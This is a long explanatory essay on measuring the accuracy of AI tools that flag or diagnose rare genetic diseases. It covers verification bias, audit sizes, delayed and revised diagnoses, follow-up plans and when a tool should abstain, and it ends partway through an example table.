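Published results can show the same distortion. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* describes PheIndex, which flagged 1,088 of 93,154 children. A review of patient charts gave it a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. At that specificity, PheIndex would have raised about 2,700 false alarms among all the children, more than twice the number it flagged. The reviewed charts must therefore have contained a far higher proportion of affected children than the population did. If the reviewers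 also picked flagged children more often than others, the 90% sensitivity is too high.

### How many unflagged patients to test

The corrected sensitivity of 37.5% depends on a single patient. If the hospital had found no cases among the 98, the estimate would have been 100%, and with two cases it would have been 23%. The exact 95% interval for 1 case in 98 runs from 0.026% to 5.6%. Among 9,800 patients, that means between 3 and 544 missed cases and a sensitivity between 10% and 96%, a range that barely excludes the naive figure of 98%.

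What matters most is how many missed patients the audit finds. If about 1 in 98 unflagged patients has a rare disease, larger audits would typically give these results:

| Unflagged patients tested | Missed patients found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 10% to 96% |
| 490 | 5 | 21% to 65% |
| 980 | 10 | 25% to 56% |
| 1,960 | 20 | 28% to 50% |

To tell whether the tool finds a quarter or half of patients, an evaluator should plan to find at least ten missed patients. Here that takes about 980 tests, nearly five times as many as the hospital ran on the flagged patients. A better tool misses fewer patients, so the audit has to be larger to find enough of them.

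Corrected estimates can be imprecise even in a large study if it checks few of the patients who test negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had their disease status checked, mostly those with high test results. The true AUC, the chance that the test scores a random affected person above a random unaffected one, was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people in which everyone is checked. The paper also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. That study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

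Using the tool's own scores to choose whom to test can reduce the number of tests an audit needs. Suppose 800 of the unflagged patients scored just below the threshold, and 80 of the 100 missed patients are among them. With Neyman allocation, an audit would need only about 445 tests to match the standard error of 980 random ones, with 161 tests going to those 800 patients and 284 to the other 9,000. This smaller audit would give a good estimate of the missed patients among the 800 but a poor one among the 9,000. About half the time, the 284 tests would find no missed patients, and by the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with about 95 in that group.

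### The Begg–Greenes correction

The calculation that turned 98% into 37.5% is a simple case of a method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It takes the share of affected people among the tested patients in each group and applies it to the whole group:

corrected sensitivity = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)

N₁ is the number of flagged patients, and p₁ is the share of the tested ones who have the disease. N₂ and p₂ are the corresponding figures for unflagged patients. The formula also works when some flagged patients go untested. In an example from Cronin and Vickers, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. The naive sensitivity is 91%, and the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

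The correction assumes that the choice of which patients get the confirming test depends only on recorded information. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that, among patients with the same initial result and the same records of anything else that influenced the choice, those who got the confirming test and those who did not must be equally likely to have the disease. A random audit guarantees this for unflagged patients. When doctors choose who gets the confirming test, the evaluator has to group patients by whatever guided the doctors and apply the correction within each group.

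Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged patients have a recorded developmental delay. Doctors test 400 of them and find 40 with a rare disease. They also test 450 of the other 9,000 and find one. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives an estimated 80 missed patients in the first and 20 in the second, so the sensitivity is again 37.5%. Combining the groups would instead give 41 cases in 850 tests, or about 473 missed patients and a sensitivity of 11%.

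If the doctors had noticed the delay but nobody had recorded it, the evaluator could not separate the groups and would be left with the 11%. This is a serious worry in rare disease, because an experienced geneticist may order a test based on a child's face or gait, which doctors often leave out of the notes. The error can also make a tool look too good, for example if the sickest patients die before anyone tests them.

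### What remains when doctors know more than the record

When unrecorded information influences which cases are tested, the evaluator can still work out a range for the sensitivity. In the first example, suppose doctors had picked the 98 unflagged patients for reasons nobody wrote down. At least one unflagged patient has a rare disease, and all 9,702 untested ones might too. The sensitivity is therefore between 0.6% and 98%, and statistical methods cannot narrow that range without another assumption.

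One fairly safe assumption is that the untested patients are no more likely to have a rare disease than the tested ones, because doctors probably test the patients who worry them most. In that case the tool missed at most about 100 patients and its sensitivity is at least 37.5%. But only one case was found, so chance could make that minimum badly wrong.

Outside estimates of how common rare diseases are can also help. The University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* estimates that 1 to 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder. If that held for the 10,000 patients, 100 to 300 of them would be affected, and the sensitivity would be between 20% and 60%. This range becomes less reliable the more the hospital's patients differ from the population behind the estimate.

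Recent statistical work reaches similar conclusions in more general settings. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm. It can give a single figure only by assuming that recorded information explains who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates which missing outcomes, if obtained, would narrow the range most for their cost. Its measure is the average loss in the worst cases, but a hospital with money for 50 more tests has to make the same choice about which cases to test.

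### The same problem in bail decisions

Computer scientists who study bail decisions face a problem closely related to verification bias. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to appear in court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that the judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes are available for testing an algorithm that might replace the judges. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have appeared in court.

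Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the differences between judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. An evaluator can start with the people a lenient judge released, have the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a strict judge's, and compare the outcomes, which are all known. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime.

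A hospital could make the same comparison between doctors. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 similar patients. The first tests 300 and finds 45 with a rare disease, while the second tests 100 and finds 25. The evaluator asks the tool to choose 100 of the first doctor's 300 tested patients. If 35 of those have a rare disease, the tool has chosen better than the second doctor with the same number of tests. But the tool chose only among patients a doctor already thought worth testing, so the result doesn't measure how many it would miss among the rest. The two doctors' patients also have to be similar, which is unlikely if the hardest cases go to the most senior geneticist.

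Medicine has a large advantage over bail because a genetic disease is present whether or not anyone looks for it. A hospital can therefore test a random sample of unflagged patients, whereas releasing a random sample of jailed defendants would be hard to defend. Some medical outcomes are more like those in bail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. It applies the usual accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and uses experts' best guesses for the rest. An evaluator might have to rely on such guesses for a patient who died without leaving a DNA sample.

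### What the Boston study measured

The Boston study that led to Kyra's diagnosis appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 and used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 diagnoses in 376 cases, a yield of 4.8% (95% interval, 2.9% to 7.5%). To work out how often the model's suggestions were right, an evaluator would also need to know how many the experts rejected.

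The team did not publish that number, and OpenAI says the researchers did not measure the workload from false positives. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, one of the study's authors, says the model usually proposed two to six genetic changes per case, and that perhaps none would be right. Across 376 cases, that comes to roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 per diagnosis. Many were probably easy to dismiss, but Catherine Brownstein says in the same discussion that an analyst can spend several hours on a variant before ruling it out. The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News.

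Rejected leads can be counted. Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, tried the flagging tool MendelScan on the records of 68,705 patients in British general practice. Doctors reviewed 227 flagged records and kept 75. The team sent 36 reports to the patients' GPs and heard back about 28. The GPs considered 9 of those diagnoses reasonable possibilities, had already excluded 6, and had a clear alternative explanation for 10. A hospital can use such a record to work out how much effort each good lead will take, though the record contains no information about patients the tool failed to flag.

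The Boston results also contain some verification bias. The reviewers could see the model's confidence scores and used them to focus on the most promising candidates. They were therefore less likely to pursue and confirm a correct suggestion if it had a low score, and some of the 358 unsolved cases may contain such a suggestion. Comparing confidence scores with confirmed diagnoses in these cases would probably also make the scores look more informative than they are.

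Seven of the 18 diagnoses were already known to clinicians elsewhere, which leaves 11 new diagnoses among 376 patients, or 2.9%. The seven are still good evidence that the model can find right answers. They are close to a blind test, because neither the model nor the Boston team had the results. Nobody knows how many of the other 358 patients also had a diagnosis on file elsewhere, so we can't calculate a success rate from the seven.

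### What reanalysis without AI would have found

Some of the Boston diagnoses would probably have turned up in any careful second look. Beggs says that the team had examined many of the cases years earlier and had not had a chance to revisit them. Brownstein describes cases where the answer was now obvious because researchers had linked a gene to the disease after the first analysis. A geneticist with a few free hours, or a simple program that checked old variants against current databases, could have found those diagnoses.

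In *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (2025), specialists from 37 centres systematically reanalysed data from 6,447 undiagnosed people in 6,004 families and diagnosed 506 of the families, or 8.4%. That yield is higher than Boston's, but the comparison can't show whether the AI helped, because the Boston patients had often been through several earlier reviews. More than half of the Boston cases were also sudden unexplained deaths of children, where the yield was only 1%.

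The study had no comparison group, and Jaech and colleagues call for one in future work. If expert reanalysis alone solved 2.4% of such cases and adding the model doubled that, a randomised trial would need about 940 cases in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Beggs estimates that about 2,000 families at his centre still lack a diagnosis, so the trial would use nearly all of them. A design that needs fewer cases would run both methods on every case, with separate reviewers, and count the diagnoses that only one method found.

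Even then, it might be unclear which part of the AI workflow had helped. An audience member asked Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. He replied that the team had put a lot of effort into curating the data and that he did not remember whether they had tested other models.

### What ThinkRare's 70% measures

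ThinkRare, the algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO), applies rules written by experts to about 300,000 patient charts. In CHEO Research Institute's *World-first AI algorithm developed at CHEO leads to rare disease diagnosis* (2024), all of the first three children with test results had a rare disease. By August 2026, Spichak had reported 21 diagnoses and a 70% success rate.

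In a February announcement, CHEO Research Institute (2026) specifies that the 70% is the share of children with test results who received a diagnosis, and reports that 41 children were referred for testing. If 21 diagnoses are 70%, about 30 children had results, and the 95% interval for 21 out of 30 is 51% to 85%. If the number of referrals was still 41 in August, about 11 children had no result yet, and the final rate for the group could be anywhere from 51% to 78%, depending on how many of those 11 are diagnosed.

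The number of flagged children who never reached a geneticist is also uncertain. The University of Ottawa reports about 5 to 10 flags a month, or 60 to 120 a year, well above the 41 referrals since ThinkRare began. Some of the children not referred may be waiting, but care teams decide after an alert whether to refer a child. If they refer only the convincing cases, part of the 70% is due to their judgment, and the positive predictive value of a flag alone is lower.

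The university compares ThinkRare's rate with about one third for children referred in the usual way. The higher rate is an advantage for a clinic with a limited number of appointments. But a tool can achieve a high rate by flagging only the clearest cases, and Spichak describes the cases that ThinkRare can spot as "the low-hanging fruit". If 1 to 3% of the 300,000 children had a rare genetic disorder, there would be 3,000 to 9,000 such children. Even if nine in ten of them already had a diagnosis, 300 to 900 would be left for ThinkRare to find, and its 21 diagnoses would be 2 to 7% of those.

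A random audit could replace that guess with a measurement, but it would be expensive. If there are 300 to 900 undiagnosed children among 300,000, the hospital would have to sequence between 3,300 and 10,000 of them to find ten. Beggs puts the cost of sequencing a genome at under $1,000, so the total could reach several million dollars. The hospital could save money by having geneticists first read a random sample of unflagged charts, then testing only the children whose charts looked suspicious. This would miss children whose charts contain too little information. Those may well be the ones ThinkRare misses too, since its project manager told Spichak that data quality is worse for patients who are not white or who live in rural areas.

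Another option is to test the model on people whose DNA researchers have already analysed for other reasons. VUMC's *Predictive model identifies patients for genetic testing* (2021) describes how a Vanderbilt team checked its model against patients in a biobank, a store of donated samples linked to health records. The model had no influence on whose DNA the biobank analysed, so its flags could not bias the answers. People who donate samples may still differ from other patients, and the check covers only the kinds of variant that the biobank's analysis can detect.

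None of these audits would show how many of the 21 children would have received a diagnosis without ThinkRare. One of the children, Antony, had been to more than 100 outpatient appointments in six specialty clinics by age 10 without any doctor finding the cause. He might have waited years more, but another child might have seen a geneticist the following month. To find out, a hospital in the planned expansion to other parts of Canada could run ThinkRare for a year before switching on the alerts and count how many of the flagged children its doctors referred anyway.

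## Recording predictions and waiting for outcomes

Some answers that are missing today will arrive over the next few years. A hospital can use them to grade its AI tool, but only if it recorded the tool's predictions before anyone knew the answers. If the hospital waits for the diagnosis and then runs the tool on the patient's file, the tool may have changed in the meantime and the file may contain the answer.

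The record of each prediction needs the exact version of the tool, its input, the full ranked answer, the stated confidence and the date. For an agent like DeepRare, the version includes the coordinating model, the bank of past cases and the web pages the agent retrieved. Patients the tool did not flag need a record too, or nobody can count the ones it missed.

An evaluator can collect these records by running the tool on old cases, running it silently on new ones, or tracking its predictions after release.

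| Design | What to freeze | What else to log | Biases that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The tool, and each file as it stood on the day of the visit | When doctors first suspected the disease, and when they confirmed it | The tool may know things that nobody knew at the time; unsolved patients are often left out |
| Silent running | The tool, for the whole trial | Missing data, technical failures, any output that reached a doctor | Doctors still choose whom to test |
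| Follow-up after release | Each version, until the next one replaces it | Who saw the output, when, and what they did | The tool affects who gets tested and how soon |

### Replaying old records

In a replay, the tool reads a patient's file as it stood at the first visit, then at the second, and so on, until the right diagnosis appears on its list. Chen and colleagues did this with RaDaR for 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals. At each of 545 visits, RaDaR read the file so far and listed up to ten diseases. Two reviewers worked out when doctors had first suspected the right disease, as shown by their naming it or ordering a test specific to it, such as an antibody test for cat-scratch disease. The team cut the last file just before that point.

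RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors' first documented suspicion in 69 patients (61.06%) and at the same visit in 29 (25.66%). It missed the disease in the other 15 (13.27%). On average, it was ahead by 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months (95% interval 0.55 to 3.21 months).

One patient's left side had shown fatty overgrowth for 16 years, and sequencing a blood sample had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit. Doctors considered it at the fourth, and a tissue biopsy supported it several months after RaDaR's suggestion. The mutation occurs in only some of the body's cells, so blood tests often miss it. An early suggestion could have led doctors to do the biopsy sooner.

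Most patients would have gained much less. Only 13 of the 113 had a lead of more than three months, and five of those had more than ten. On average, the patients had already been ill for 40 months when they reached these hospitals, so a lead of 1.87 months is about 4% of the whole wait. Chen and colleagues report that the lead was 50.18% of the time patients spent at the hospital before doctors suspected the disease. That figure averages each patient's percentage, so cutting a wait from two weeks to one counts as much as cutting it from two years to one. As a share of the average time at the hospital, 5.78 months, the lead was 32%. The team argues that RaDaR might help more if doctors used it earlier in the illness, though the files would then contain less information.

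The bigger weakness is that all 113 patients had a confirmed rare disease, so the replay could not measure false alarms. With nearly five visits per patient and up to ten diseases per visit, RaDaR could make about 48 suggestions for each patient, and it got credit if one was right. The credit was dated from the first visit at which the correct disease appeared, even if RaDaR dropped it from the next list. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the 61.06% counts all ten suggestions or only the first five. The result is good evidence that RaDaR can often name a rare disease before doctors write it down. Nobody knows how many wrong suggestions doctors would have had to follow up to gain those 1.87 months, or what RaDaR would have suggested for patients with common illnesses.

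A replay can count false alarms if it includes people without the disease. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran MendelScan's 42 algorithms on the British general-practice records of 39,655 patients with one of 34 rare diseases and two million patients chosen at random. The median algorithm flagged 3.8% of patients with the disease it was designed to detect, and about 1 in 32 of its flags would be correct in the general population. Several of the researchers work for MendelScan's maker, but the results are unfavorable to the product.

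Even the 3.8% may be too high, because it counts flags raised after diagnosis. Most of the flags for Turner syndrome came after diagnosis, too late to help the patient, and may have been responses to tests or treatment that the diagnosis had prompted. However, some of the two million may have had an undiagnosed disease, in which case a few of the flags counted as false alarms were correct.

Replays can also give a tool knowledge that nobody had at the time. A language model trained in 2026 may diagnose a patient from a 2019 file using a link between a gene and a disease that researchers found in 2022. An agent that searches the web can also find later research. This is acceptable if the hospital wants to know how the tool would do on a similar patient tomorrow, but any claim about how many years the tool would have saved a past patient is unreliable.

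The file also depends on which tests the doctors chose to order. Chen and colleagues found that each new imaging or procedure result raised the odds of RaDaR moving from a wrong answer to the right one by about 15%. Doctors who had read RaDaR's earlier, wrong lists might have ordered different tests, and a replay can't show what the results would have been.

### Running silently on live cases

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients, but the hospital hides the output from the doctors treating them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, argue for such trials because there is too little evidence of how AI tools perform in the particular hospitals that use them. For rare disease, a silent trial also prevents the answer from leaking into the input, since nobody has it yet, and prevents the tool from influencing which patients doctors test.

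Most silent trials are in fields where answers come quickly. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes one in Britain's National Health Service, in which reviewers assessed the AI's output retrospectively. A radiologist's report is usually available for comparison soon after an X-ray. A silent trial of a rare-disease tool would end with most of its answers missing unless it ran for years. A short trial can still reveal technical faults, such as notes that arrive too late for the tool to read. But as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, a silent trial cannot directly establish whether the tool saves doctors time, because they don't use it during the trial.

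Running the tool silently for years raises an ethical problem, because a child may be harmed if the tool correctly flags a treatable disease and the hospital hides the flag. One compromise is for a clinician outside the care team to read the flags for an agreed list of treatable diseases and alert the child's doctors when a flag looks convincing. The log should mark those patients, because the trial is no longer silent for them.

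*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in what researchers mean by the term.

Prospective studies are uncommon. In *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, the review of paediatric tools, only 12 of the 81 studies (14.8%) had a prospective component. Probably even fewer waited years for outcomes, since a study can be prospective and still recruit only patients whose results are due within weeks.

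### Following predictions after release

Once doctors can see the tool's output, it starts to affect the outcomes. They may test flagged patients sooner and, reassured by the absence of a flag, test others later. A doctor may also copy the tool's suggestion into the notes, where the tool will read it at the next visit as if it were independent evidence. The log should record which suggestions came from the tool.

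Many flagged patients never get a confirmed answer because they don't reply when contacted. *Automated electronic health record-based screening for Fabry disease* describes a German programme that searched records for unexplained thickening of the heart muscle, which Fabry disease can cause. Of the 198 patients in the study, about half replied to the hospital's letters, 55 had a genetic test, and one had the disease. The study reports a prevalence of 0.5% (1 in 198), which counts all 143 untested patients as unaffected. Among those tested, the prevalence was 1.8%.

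The law requires some follow-up for tools that count as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report, generally within 30 days of learning of it, that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA can order further surveillance of some devices, but it has no general rule that makers of AI tools must keep measuring accuracy. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future updates in advance, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

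The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring every manufacturer to actively collect data on how its device performs throughout the device's life, and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act will add monitoring and logging duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet.

None of these rules specifies how long a manufacturer must wait for a diagnosis or how many unflagged patients to test. Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the harm. When a tool misses a rare disease, the patient remains undiagnosed, and there may be nothing to report.

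### Allowing for answers that are still on their way

Suppose a tool flagged 100 patients a year ago and doctors have since confirmed a rare disease in 20 of them. The other 80 are not all false alarms. Statisticians call their outcomes censored, meaning that the evaluator knows only that no confirmation had come by the last check. If half of all eventual confirmations arrive within a year, then

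20 / 0.5 = 40

so about 40 of the 100 flags will eventually turn out to be correct. With 20 confirmations, the 95% interval is about 25 to 58, even if the evaluator knows the delay exactly. The estimate is also sensitive to the delay. It would be 30 if two thirds of confirmations arrived within a year, and 60 if only one third did.

Flags of different ages need different corrections. Suppose that 30% of confirmations arrive within six months, 50% within a year and 75% within two years. A hospital has 100 flags of each age, with 12, 20 and 30 confirmations. The raw rate is 62 out of 300, or 21%. To correct it, the evaluator divides the 62 by the number of confirmations there would be by now if every flag were correct:

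62 / (30 + 50 + 75) = 40%

If the six-month-old flags came from a new version of the tool and the two-year-old ones from the version it replaced, the new version would look much worse, with 12% of its flags confirmed compared with 30%, even though the two versions are equally good. A simple way to avoid this mistake is to compare the share of each version's flags that were confirmed within six months.

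Corrected figures become inaccurate when the delay changes. If the genetics laboratory develops a backlog and only a quarter of confirmations arrive within a year, the same tool would have 10 confirmations after a year instead of 20. A monitor that still assumed half had arrived would estimate 20 correct flags in 100, and the hospital might withdraw a tool that had not changed. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the tool got worse and only 20 of its 100 flags were correct, but a faster laboratory confirmed all 20 within the year, the monitor would still estimate 40.

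To tell these situations apart, the hospital should log when each patient was referred, when the sample reached the laboratory and when the result came back. A backlog lengthens the time a sample spends in the laboratory, which a worse tool should not affect. The hospital must also estimate the delay from flags old enough for nearly all their answers to have arrived. An estimate based only on diagnoses made so far would be too short because it would leave out the slowest ones.

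### Answers that change

A confirmed diagnosis can later turn out to be wrong. In *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, Harrison and Rehm (2019) followed classifications in ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories submit their judgments on genetic variants. Of 36,808 variants classified as likely pathogenic from 2016 onwards, laboratories had reclassified 796 (2.2%) by July 2019. They upgraded 625 to pathogenic and downgraded 171, fewer than 1 in 200 of all the variants. Of those downgraded, 165 became uncertain and 6 became benign or likely benign.

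But a classification can change only if someone goes back to it. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* reports that laboratories do not usually review old variants systematically and tend to wait for a reason to look again. *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* reviewed variants five years after the first report. Of 20 once classified as likely pathogenic, it upgraded 6, left 5 unchanged, downgraded 8 to uncertain and could not classify the last. Of 37 first classified as pathogenic, 35 remained pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Twenty variants is a small sample, and classifications from a research study may have been less secure than those from testing laboratories. Still, 8 in 20 is so far above 1 in 200 that the ClinVar figure probably greatly underestimates how many would fail a fresh review.

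Frequent revision can even be a good sign. In *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared ClinVar with HGMD, a commercial database that revises its disease-causing variants about one sixth as often. They checked both databases against the genomes of 2,504 adults, of whom they expected fewer than one to have the inherited metabolic disorders they studied. HGMD's variants implied about a hundred times as many affected people as ClinVar's did.

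Cases without a diagnosis change too. The European programme Solve-RD, whose reanalysis solved 506 of 6,004 families, also looked into why earlier analyses had passed over 461 of the variants responsible. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* gives the reasons:

| Why earlier analyses had not counted the variant | Variants |
|---|---|
| Its gene had no established link to disease when the project began | 67 |
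| ClinVar's entry for it was new or had changed since | 117 |
| ClinVar listed it as pathogenic, but the patient's symptoms did not seem to fit | 70 |
| It was not in ClinVar, and the project's own experts classified it | 207 |

If an AI tool had suggested one of these variants during the first analysis, an evaluator would probably have counted the suggestion as wrong. Only 67 of the 461 depended on a newly established disease gene, so a hospital can find many of its missing diagnoses without waiting for new discoveries. The expert review took about 43 minutes per patient, or roughly eight and a half hours for each family diagnosed. Another 344 families had a candidate diagnosis that was still unconfirmed.

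Solve-RD reanalysed only unsolved cases, which is sensible for a programme meant to help undiagnosed patients. An evaluator who did the same would bias the tool's score upwards, because the recheck could add correct diagnoses but would miss any confirmed ones that turned out to be wrong. Suppose doctors have confirmed 40 of a tool's 100 flags, and 10 of those diagnoses are based on likely pathogenic variants. Rechecking the 60 unconfirmed flags produces three more diagnoses and raises the score to 43%. If the evaluator also rechecks the 10 diagnoses based on likely pathogenic variants and four are overturned, the score is 39%.

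New classifications may also depend on AI. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* describes a testing laboratory's classification system from 2016 to 2025. The laboratory had reclassified 3,834 uncertain variants since an early version of the system, and 73% of those reclassifications relied on kinds of evidence added after that version. In a simulation on 615,341 recent classifications, removing the AI-related evidence changed 21% of them. A diagnosis tool that uses similar predictions may agree with a new label because the same error affected both. An evaluator who records the evidence behind each label can recalculate the score without the labels that depend on AI.

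The hospital may not hear about a change to a variant's classification. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the records of 5,158 patients with ClinVar and found that at least 1.6% of the variant classifications in use were out of date. In 26 cases the laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient. The evaluator should therefore look up each variant directly and keep the old label and its date next to the new one.

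### Early stand-ins for the final answer

When the final outcome is years away, researchers often measure something that comes sooner, called a surrogate outcome. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, which can take decades to count, so the Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers instead. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

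*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial of 105,934 women. The trial randomly assigned them either to screening in which AI helped radiologists or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

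Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity makes AI look better than the interval-cancer rates do, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Together with those rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is about 76 more cancers found with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found, whether or not finding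 it helps the woman. The interval-cancer rate is a better proxy for benefit because it counts cancers that screening failed to catch.

A hospital could likewise count interval diagnoses, which are rare diseases that doctors diagnose within two years in patients the tool did not flag. This would cost far less than testing a random sample, but it would give only a minimum number of missed cases. For a disease as slow to diagnose as hereditary angioedema, a two-year count would leave out most of the tool's failures. The count could still help compare two tools on similar patients.

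Another early signal is whether a geneticist thinks a flag is worth testing. Suppose that in past cases, 60% of the flags geneticists accepted led to a diagnosis, and testing a sample of the rejected ones confirmed 5%. If geneticists accept 50 of 100 new flags, the hospital can expect about 32 or 33 of the 100 to be correct. A new version of the tool adds a well-written explanation to each flag, and geneticists accept 70. At the old rates, about 43 or 44 would be correct. But if the 20 extra flags are weak ones that geneticists accepted because the explanations were persuasive, the number of correct flags is still 32 or 33.

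An early outcome that predicted the final outcome well in the past is a valid stand-in for it when testing a new version only if the new version has not changed the relationship between the two. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome during a silent trial, which removes this danger because the doctors never see the tool's output. The hospital could record whether doctors referred each flagged patient on their own within six months. However, this measure would give the tool no credit for flagging patients the doctors overlooked, who are the patients it could help most.

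### A follow-up plan

The hospital should write its plan before the first prediction, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the results.

**Audit rate.** The hospital in the earlier example, with 9,800 unflagged patients, needed about 980 tests to find ten missed cases. If it sees a similar group every year, testing a random 1 in 50 of the unflagged patients would take 196 tests a year and reach 980 in five years. An update to the tool partway through would leave fewer tests for each version. The hospital can reuse some earlier results by running the new version on the files of patients it has already tested, using only what those files contained before the test.

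Each case could be reviewed six months, one year, two years and five years after the prediction. The early reviews measure how long answers take to arrive. The two-year review follows *The new frontier of newborn screening*, which says expert panels aim to re-evaluate likely pathogenic and uncertain variants every two years. By five years, many of the uncertain variants that will be reclassified will have been, since those that changed in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* took about three years on average. At each review, someone should mark the case as confirmed, ruled out, still open or lost to follow-up, and recheck confirmed cases as well as open ones.

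**Stopping rule.** For the tool that raises 100 flags a year, with 20 confirmed after one year, the hospital might decide on a pause if a year's flags produce 13 confirmations or fewer. If the tool's accuracy halved, the chance of a pause in any one year would be 88%. If its accuracy had not changed, bad luck would still create a 5% chance of a pause each year, or 21% over five years. Lowering the limit to 11 cuts that five-year risk to 6%, but it also cuts the one-year chance of detecting a halving to 70%. Before acting on either limit, the hospital should check whether the laboratory has slowed down.

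This rule is also slow. A fault that appears in January affects that year's flags, and the last of those will not be a year old until the following December, so nearly two years can pass before the rule applies. The hospital also needs faster alarms, such as one for a sudden change in the number of flags per week or in the number of HPO terms the tool extracts per patient. These counts don't measure accuracy, but a change in either can expose a broken data feed within days. A report of serious harm should trigger a review at once, whatever the counts.

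Some cases will still be open after five years. If doctors have confirmed 38 of 100 flags, ruled out 50 and reached no answer on 12, the hospital should report that between 38% and 50% of the flags were correct.

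## Deciding when the system should abstain

In selective prediction, a hospital's diagnostic tool abstains on some cases, which go to a specialist or back for more tests. The hospital has to decide how confident the tool must be before it answers, and it usually has few confirmed cases to base that decision on.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a wrong diagnosis costs 20 units in needless tests, wrong treatment and lost time, a referral costs 1, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. If the tool's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 20 × (1 − p). Answering is at least as good as referring when

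20 × (1 − p) ≤ 1

which means that p must be at least 95%. This is Chow's rule, after C. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In general, the tool should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. If an error cost 5 instead of 20, the threshold would be 80%.

Some errors are worse than others. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, sets a separate penalty for each mistake. Classifying a patient with atypical parkinsonism as healthy has a penalty of 6, while the reverse has a penalty of 1. The tool can also name two conditions, for a penalty of 0.5. If it has narrowed the diagnosis to Parkinson's disease or atypical parkinsonism, naming only Parkinson's has a penalty of 4 when the patient has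 the atypical form. It is therefore better to name both unless the tool assigns Parkinson's a probability of at least 87.5%.

Chow's rule works only if the tool's confidence is well calibrated. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the average loss per answer is 3, three times the loss from a referral. The Boston model's scores were not probabilities, so a hospital would first have to use confirmed cases to measure how often answers with a given score are right.

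### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the tool answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The table shows an example with ten confirmed cases, sorted from the tool's most confident diagnosis to its least. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the tool answers that case and all the cases above it.

| Case | Confidence | Diagnosis | Coverage | Selective risk |
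|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Right | 10% | 0% |
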